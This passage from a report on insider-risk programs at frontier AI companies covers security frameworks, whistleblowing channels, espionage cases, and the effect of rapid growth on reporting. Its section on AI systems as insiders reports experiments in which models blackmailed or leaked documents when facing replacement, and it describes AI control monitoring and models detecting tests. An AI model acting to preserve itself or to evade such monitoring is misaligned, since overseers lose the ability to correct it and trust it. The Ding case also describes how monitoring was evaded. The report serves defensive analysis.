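Critics objected that Anthropic had loosened the standard just before it had to meet it. The timing does look bad, and the people left out of scope are the ones best placed to steal a model. But an engineer who is out of scope still needs a second person's approval and faces the same limit on outgoing data. Outsiders can at least see what the guarantee doesn't cover, which most companies' policies don't allow. Anthropic also promised to strengthen these defenses as it prepared for the next level, ASL-4.

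Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It comes with a roadmap of goals, and the company promises to grade its own progress on them in public. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, whether people or models. The roadmap isn't evidence that such a system exists. Such a system would give the company an unusually complete record of what its researchers do, and the rules on who may search it would matter as much as the software.

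Under version 3, Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which explain what its models can do, how they could cause harm and which safeguards are in place. Readers can use them to check whether the company's security claims still exclude engineers with access to the weights. But a description of safeguards can't replace figures on how many concerns employees raised or how long the company took to review them.

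### RAND's levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, gives companies a common five-level scale for security. Each level describes the attackers that a company's security at that level would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
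| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at level 3, and RAND lists an insider threat program among the steps companies should take soon. It also recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Insiders working for a foreign intelligence service are a harder problem and fall under levels 4 and 5. Anthropic also excluded these insiders from ASL-3, along with any employee with access to the weights who acts alone, so ASL-3 covers fewer types of insider than RAND's level 3.

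### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In 2025, Google DeepMind linked its safety framework to RAND's scale of security levels. It recommended level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate a research team's work. These recommendations are for the future and don't show which level Google has reached.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had uploaded more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account over about a year. He got past Google's monitoring by pasting text into a notes app on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDFs. According to the indictment, he also had a colleague scan his badge so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China. Google discovered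 the full extent of the copying only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

The colleague who scanned another employee's badge had evidence, which no software had flagged. The favor may have seemed harmless, much as Jerry Whitworth's colleagues saw nothing wrong with his taking classified papers home. Google could have made the favor easier to refuse by telling staff plainly that nobody may scan another person's badge.

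Meta promised in its February 2025 framework that only a small group of experts would have access to a model it judges to be a critical risk. It also promised to secure such a model, but only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so an outsider would struggle to show that Meta had broken that promise. The same month, Meta confirmed that it had fired about 20 people for leaking confidential information. The firings are evidence that Meta enforces its rules, but they don't show whether it treated those people fairly or whether leaks fell afterward.

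xAI's risk framework of August 2025 states that its security is good enough to keep a motivated thief without a government's backing from stealing critical information about its models. The framework offers little detail an outsider could use to check this. The same month, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied trade secrets before leaving for OpenAI. The lawsuit shows that xAI can examine what a departing employee copied, at least afterward.

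### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more specific about insiders than any of these companies' frameworks. Its chapter on safety and security asks companies to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and insiders have to be among them. It also asks them to:

- run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access
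- train people to recognize and report insider threats
- reduce the chance that a model copies itself out of the company's systems, for instance by running it in an isolated environment
- check training data for signs of tampering

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code covers screening people and training them to report insider threats, but its section on insiders doesn't mention help for employees in trouble, so a company could follow that section in full and still have a purely punitive program.

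### Channels for safety concerns

An employee may be worried about the company itself rather than a colleague. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel where employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's AI safety law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, withholding each report from any executive it accuses.

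The monthly update is a good rule, because people are less willing to report again when their earlier report seems to have had no effect. But the requirement covers only a small group of employees. An office manager or contractor with the same information has no right to use this channel, although other whistleblower laws may protect them.

OpenAI promised a hotline for anonymous reports in March 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute noted that OpenAI published it after press reports about agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing the company. Employees and outsiders can compare the published policy with what the company does, but publication doesn't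 settle how OpenAI treats people who speak up, which is part of the dispute over the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

In its policy, Anthropic promises that staff can anonymously report a failure to follow the policy, that it will protect them from retaliation, and that reports about the official in charge can go to the board. xAI promises to protect employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. None of the companies appears to publish how many reports it receives or what share leads to a change.

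A company should keep these channels separate from its insider-risk hub. An employee who suspects a safety complaint will go to the people who investigate leaks may call a journalist instead.

### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint, which gives the government's account. *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, adds details from the BBC and CNBC.

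| Date in 2026 | Event or allegation |
|---|---|
| August 17 to September 16 | Alfozan allegedly asks a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives and outside partners meet |
| September 24 to 30 | A chatbot account in his wife's name, which prosecutors link to him, allegedly asks how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder |
| About September 28 | Somebody installs a recorder in an executive conference room |
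| September 30 | OpenAI staff find it |
| October 5 | A camera records Alfozan in the room, where he appears to look behind the television |
| October 9 | The FBI arrests him |
| October 13 | The court unseals the complaint |

The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television, and its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter it, but cameras had shown him nearby on several earlier dates. On October 5 he also allegedly left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder.

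OpenAI fired him and referred the matter to the FBI. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the company said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who had planted it, and had found no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI didn't mention documents or conversations in the statement, but prosecutors later alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Prosecutors also say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, according to a CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To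 Be Released* (2026).

The purpose of the recordings is unclear. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting Alfozan for a job on an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They also say he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, three days after his arrest. But they haven't charged him with espionage, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". In November the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished.

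On October 19, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered the former OpenAI engineer held in jail until trial as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his whole bail, which Tse compared to a blank check. On November 24, Tse approved his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

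The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. A hearing was due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His attorney says he has followed every condition and isn't a flight risk, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His trial is set for January 20, 2027, and he faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

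### Detection and reporting in the case

OpenAI found the recorder about two days after somebody installed it, but it may have taken much longer to notice the alleged conduct as a whole. If prosecutors are right about the September recordings, somebody had already been recording conversations at the company for weeks. Some of these may have been meetings that Alfozan was entitled to attend, and a phone in a pocket could have captured them.

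The discovery was also physical, since software that monitors for large downloads won't detect a recorder that saves sound to its own memory card. Public accounts of the complaint don't explain whether OpenAI staff were searching the room for bugs or found this one by chance. If staff found it in a routine search, the company has a working control that others could copy. If someone happened to look behind the television, the company was lucky, though that person also deserves credit for reporting the wad of toilet paper to security instead of throwing it away.

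The digital records seem to have been most useful once OpenAI had the device and knew what to look for. The questions about meeting rooms began six weeks before the installation, but an alert based on such questions would mostly flag assistants, event staff and engineers trying to find a room. A company could instead hide executives' calendars from people who don't need to see them, which would barely inconvenience honest employees and wouldn't put anyone under suspicion.

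If a hub had known about the questions and had also heard that the same engineer kept appearing near a room he had no reason to enter, it could have asked his manager for an explanation. But someone would first have had to notice him there and report it. People who saw him may have assumed he was waiting for a meeting. No public account mentions a colleague who reported him, so the case is poor evidence of whether OpenAI's reporting culture was good or bad.

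OpenAI's response after September 30 was more deliberate. It apparently waited until the camera recorded the visit of October 5, and the arrest followed four days later. If Alfozan was guilty, questioning him at once could have given him time to destroy evidence or leave the country. But while a company waits, a suspect may go on collecting information. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI quietly reduced his access in the meantime, which would have lowered that risk.

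The useful signs in this case were actions anyone could have taken, such as entering a room without permission, so it would be a mistake to respond by watching Saudi or other foreign employees more closely. Frontier AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, and nearly all of them will do nothing wrong.

The case provides little evidence for either side of the argument about support and punishment. Nobody has publicly suggested that Alfozan had a grievance against OpenAI, so there is no reason to think a kinder manager would have made a difference. The threat of prison didn't prevent the recording either, whoever was responsible, though keeping the room locked between meetings might have.

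### AI systems as insiders

Some researchers want to extend insider-risk programs to AI models, which increasingly have access to the same code and data as employees. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes treating a model like an untrusted insider, with limited access, logs of what it does and checks for unusual behavior. In a related line of research, known as AI control, a weaker but more trusted model reviews a stronger model's work and sends the most suspicious parts to a person. There is some experimental evidence that models can act like malicious insiders. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, and some of them resorted to blackmail or leaked documents when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Companies can apply the rule from existing insider-risk programs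 that no one approves their own access, and employees can use those programs' reporting channels when a model behaves oddly. A company can also test a model more extensively than an employee, by giving it thousands of staged chances to steal something before trusting it with real data, though the results mean less if the model can tell that it's being tested.

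## Running a program when a company grows fast

Frontier AI companies are building insider-risk programs while most of their employees are still new. In a fast-growing company, few colleagues have known each other long enough to notice a change in behavior.

Suppose a company grows from 1,500 to 4,500 people in a year while 150 of its original staff leave. The 1,350 who stay make up 30 percent of the workforce. The other 3,150, or 70 percent, have been there for less than a year. That share would be the same if some of the new hires also left and the company replaced them.

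Familiarity between colleagues is even scarcer, because both people need to have spent time at the company. If 30 percent of staff have been there for more than a year and the company mixes old and new staff at random, both people have been there that long in only 9 percent of pairs (0.3 × 0.3). Keeping the old teams together would preserve more of these relationships, but the remaining teams would consist entirely of newcomers, with nobody who knows where to take a concern. Spreading the experienced people out puts about three of them on each team of ten, which is probably better for reporting.

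### Headcounts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year during 2024, then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality.

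OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026). These figures are uncertain because Tetley summarizes a Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed people. OpenAI may also have missed its target.

| Company and period | Growth | Share of newcomers if nobody left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under a year to late 2024 | 300 to 950 | 68% |
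| Anthropic, 21 months to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 82% |
| OpenAI, March to December 2026 (plan) | 4,500 to 8,000 | 44% |

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has worked there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The company hasn't published a figure, but the estimate is plausible. If Anthropic's headcount has grown at a steady rate since the end of 2024, it has doubled about every eight and a half months, so half of its staff would have joined within the past eight and a half months even if nobody had left.

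### How many cases to expect

A hub's workload grows with the company. The average number of open cases is the number of concerns raised per week times the number of weeks each stays open. Suppose employees raise two concerns a year for every 100 staff, and each stays open for six weeks. At 1,500 staff, the hub receives 30 concerns a year and has three or four open at a time. At 4,500, it receives 90 and has about ten open (90 × 6 / 52). At 8,000, the headcount OpenAI planned for, it would have about 18 open.

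The hub will have ten concerns open on average, but if they arrive at random, it will have 15 or more open about a tenth of the time. An analyst who can handle five cases at once closes about 43 a year, so two analysts would close about 87 and slowly fall behind. The 4,500-person company therefore needs a third analyst or a faster way to close simple cases.

The company also has to staff the hub for its future headcount. If it grew steadily from 1,500 to 4,500 employees over a year, its average headcount was 3,000, and the hub received about 60 concerns. At the same rate, 4,500 employees would raise about 90 concerns a year, so a manager who staffs the hub for another 60 will be a third short from the first day of the next year.

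The rate of two per 100 is only a planning assumption. Newcomers may raise fewer concerns because they don't know the channel exists, so a hub with only five open cases at 4,500 staff shouldn't treat the low count as a good sign. A successful training campaign could also double the number of concerns raised.

### What growth does to reporting and access

Growth usually creates a shortage of experienced managers. With one manager for every eight other employees, a company of 1,500 has 167 managers, and a company of 4,500 needs 500. If the company can find only 150 more, each manager will have about 13 people, and nearly half of the managers will be new to the job. With four hours a week for individual meetings, a manager can give eight people half an hour each, but 13 people only about 18 minutes each. That is enough time to discuss work, but probably not enough for employees to bring up personal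 problems such as a sick parent.

New employees don't know what is normal at the company. An engineer in her third week who sees a colleague copy a model to a portable drive may assume that this is how people work there. She is also trying to make friends and get through her first review, so she has reasons not to ask.

A named contact in the security office can't easily reach everyone in a fast-growing company by visiting teams. If she visits three teams of ten a week, she can meet 1,500 employees in about a year, but meeting 4,500 would take nearly three years, and many of those she met first would have left by then. She would do better to speak at orientation, where one short session every Monday would reach all of the roughly 60 people the company hires each week.

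Companies that can't hire fast enough often bring in contractors, who come and go faster than employees. A company that has 500 contractors at a time, each staying three months, has 2,000 contractor departures a year. If it fails to close 2 percent of their accounts, 40 people a year can still log in after they leave. HR may not know that they have left, because their contracts are with another firm. Every contractor account should expire on a set date unless a manager renews it.

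A fast-growing company can keep informal access habits long after it has outgrown them. A startup of 40 people may let everyone open every file because they all sit in one room. If it never changes that default, 1,200 researchers may later be able to open the same files. If five in every 10,000 people would do serious harm, a group of 40 has a 2 percent chance of including at least one of them, while a group of 1,200 has a 45 percent chance. The risk grows further if people keep their old access when they change teams.

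Open internal discussion does a lot of good, but it has a similar problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, he talks to staff for an hour every two weeks about subjects such as product strategy and geopolitics, and answers their questions on Slack. Employees who see him answer awkward questions may be more willing to raise concerns. But thousands of people, most of whom have known one another for less than a year, have to keep anything he says at these meetings secret.

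Amodei also says that everyone at Anthropic trusts that everyone else is "working for the right reason". This is pleasant, but a newcomer who has doubts about a colleague may feel that reporting them would be disloyal. His account may also be too favorable. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a company that now has "many silos and secrets", though Vendrov worked there in 2022 and 2023 and says he has very little idea what happens there today. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company can discuss its strategy openly while keeping individual projects secret.

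### High pay and rival offers

Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 each per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). Much of that is probably stock, despite the word "wages" in the headline. In the first half of 2026, the company's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier and its cash pay by $510 million. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards.

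High pay makes a bribe less tempting, and unvested shares give an employee more to lose by stealing. But such pay may also discourage reporting. Employees with security clearances hesitated to report colleagues who might lose their jobs, and a colleague at an AI company might also lose millions. Employees who make honest mistakes have the same reason to hide them. A written promise not to punish self-reported mistakes therefore matters more at these companies than at most.

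Stock can also cause resentment. Kedrosky points out that early employees may hold stock they got cheaply, while recent hires got theirs at much higher prices. According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 created hundreds of millionaires. A recent hire who does the same work as a millionaire may feel underpaid, even on a high salary. The company can't give everyone the same share price, but managers can explain how it sets stock awards before people start comparing them.

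Rival offers are so common in this industry that Amodei asks new hires to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses as high as nine figures (Wilkins, *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*). A hub shouldn't treat a competing offer as a warning sign, because it would then have to watch most of the company's best researchers.

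Departures deserve more attention. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that many employees would leave (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). If a tenth of the 5,300 employees left within a year, the company would have about ten departures a week. It would need a routine for closing their accounts, because a manager who improvises will eventually forget one.

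### What to build first

A company that is about to triple in size can't build every part of a program at once. The table gives one sensible order for building the parts and shows which ones a firm of 200 people can leave out.

| Step | Why it comes here | What a 200-person firm can skip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List of critical assets | The company can't limit access until it knows what to protect | Formal scoring; one page is enough |
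| 2. Owner and legal counsel | Someone must be able to act on the first report, within limits a lawyer has checked | A full-time post; an executive and an outside lawyer can share the work |
| 3. Reporting channel | It is cheap, starts working within weeks and needs only an owner to receive reports | A hotline vendor; a named contact and a deputy will do, with a separate route for reports about executives |
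| 4. Manager training | Managers hear most concerns first and now have somewhere to send them | Everything except one practice session for its 20 or so managers |
| 5. Hub | Reports now arrive often enough for departments to need a regular meeting | A standing team; the owner, HR and the lawyer can meet when there is a case |
| 6. Monitoring | Most alerts are false, so people who can check them fairly must be in place first | Software that scores behavior; an alert for bulk copying of listed assets is enough |
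| 7. Audit | An auditor needs closed cases to examine | A regular audit; with about four cases a year, an outsider can read every file |

Under the same assumptions as before, the 200-person firm would have no open case about 63 percent of the time, so a standing hub would have no cases to discuss at most of its meetings. A small firm should still complete the first three steps properly, because they require few resources and are hard to improvise after a theft.

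The order has some exceptions. The company should start keeping activity logs in the first week, even though nobody will analyze them routinely until the sixth step, because it can't recreate logs it never kept. It should also limit access to its most valuable files as soon as it has listed them. It can't wait for any of these steps before planning for threats of violence or doing what the rules for classified work require.

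Training managers before the hub exists is the most debatable choice. If 300 managers learn to recognize a concern in March and the hub first meets in September, reports will pile up with the owner over the summer, and people who get no reply may not report again. The two steps should be only weeks apart. The first three steps should also happen quickly, because the company hires about 260 people a month, and until there is a reporting channel, none of them will hear about one in orientation.

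This order is a judgment, because there is little evidence about how to build a program during rapid growth. ODNI's *Establish an Insider Risk Program*, a resource page for research organizations, lists 12 online courses and more than two dozen job aids, including a sample program plan, a course on running a hub and material on fairness at work. But it doesn't recommend an order, and its industry guides cover food, agriculture and healthcare, not AI. The accounts from fast-growing technology companies help even less. They are mostly interviews, press reports and one former employee's memories, and none compares a company that built its program early with one that built it late.

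### Do controls slow research and drive people away?

Controls take time, and that time is expensive. Suppose 600 researchers each request access once a week and lose half an hour waiting. Together they lose 300 hours a week, the work of seven or eight people. At $100,000 per person per month, this costs about $750,000 a month. If each request instead held up a whole day's work, the company would lose the work of 120 people, or $12 million a month. The cost therefore depends far more on the length of the delay than on the existence of the rule. A company can shorten the delay by approving routine requests automatically and giving every approver a deputy.

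A researcher who can't see another team's results may repeat a failed experiment or miss a flaw she would have noticed in casual conversation. Restricting information can also make the work less safe, because employees can't object to a risk they don't know about. This is a good reason to leave most discussion open while restricting model weights and a few valuable methods.

The claim that controls drive people away is harder to assess. Practitioners in the CyLab survey worried about it, and a researcher with three competing offers can leave more easily than most employees. But no published figures appear to show how many people have left an AI company because of its security rules. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was reported worldwide, left over the company's approach to safety. Some researchers who think AI is dangerous may prefer an employer that guards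 its models carefully.

The opposing claim is that controls do more damage when a company introduces them late and suddenly. Employees usually accept a rule that was in place when they joined, but they may take the loss of access they have always had as an accusation. Delay also increases the number of people who have to change their habits. If the company restricts a shared folder when it has 1,500 staff, only those 1,500 have to adjust, compared with 4,500 if it waits a year.

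OpenAI seems to have introduced the fingerprint scans and secrecy rules reported in July 2025 after much of its growth. Wilkins gives no evidence of how employees reacted to them. OpenAI planned to hire thousands more people the following year, so it can't have thought the restrictions made recruiting impossible. But very high pay could lead people to accept restrictions that annoy them a good deal.

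Early controls can also be a mistake. A firm of 40 people may not yet know which of its ideas are valuable, and could spend months protecting a product it later abandons. On balance, the case for acting early is strong for limits on access, which are easy to introduce early and hard to add later. It is much weaker for monitoring individuals, which can cause resentment in a company of any size and needs a working hub.

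A company that has already grown can still limit the damage. A careful explanation from a senior executive should help, as it did at Greenberg's factories. The company could announce the new access limits two weeks ahead, apply them to executives too, and let people keep any access they can justify in a sentence. After three months, it should publish how many requests it refused and how long people waited, and remove any restriction that nobody can explain.
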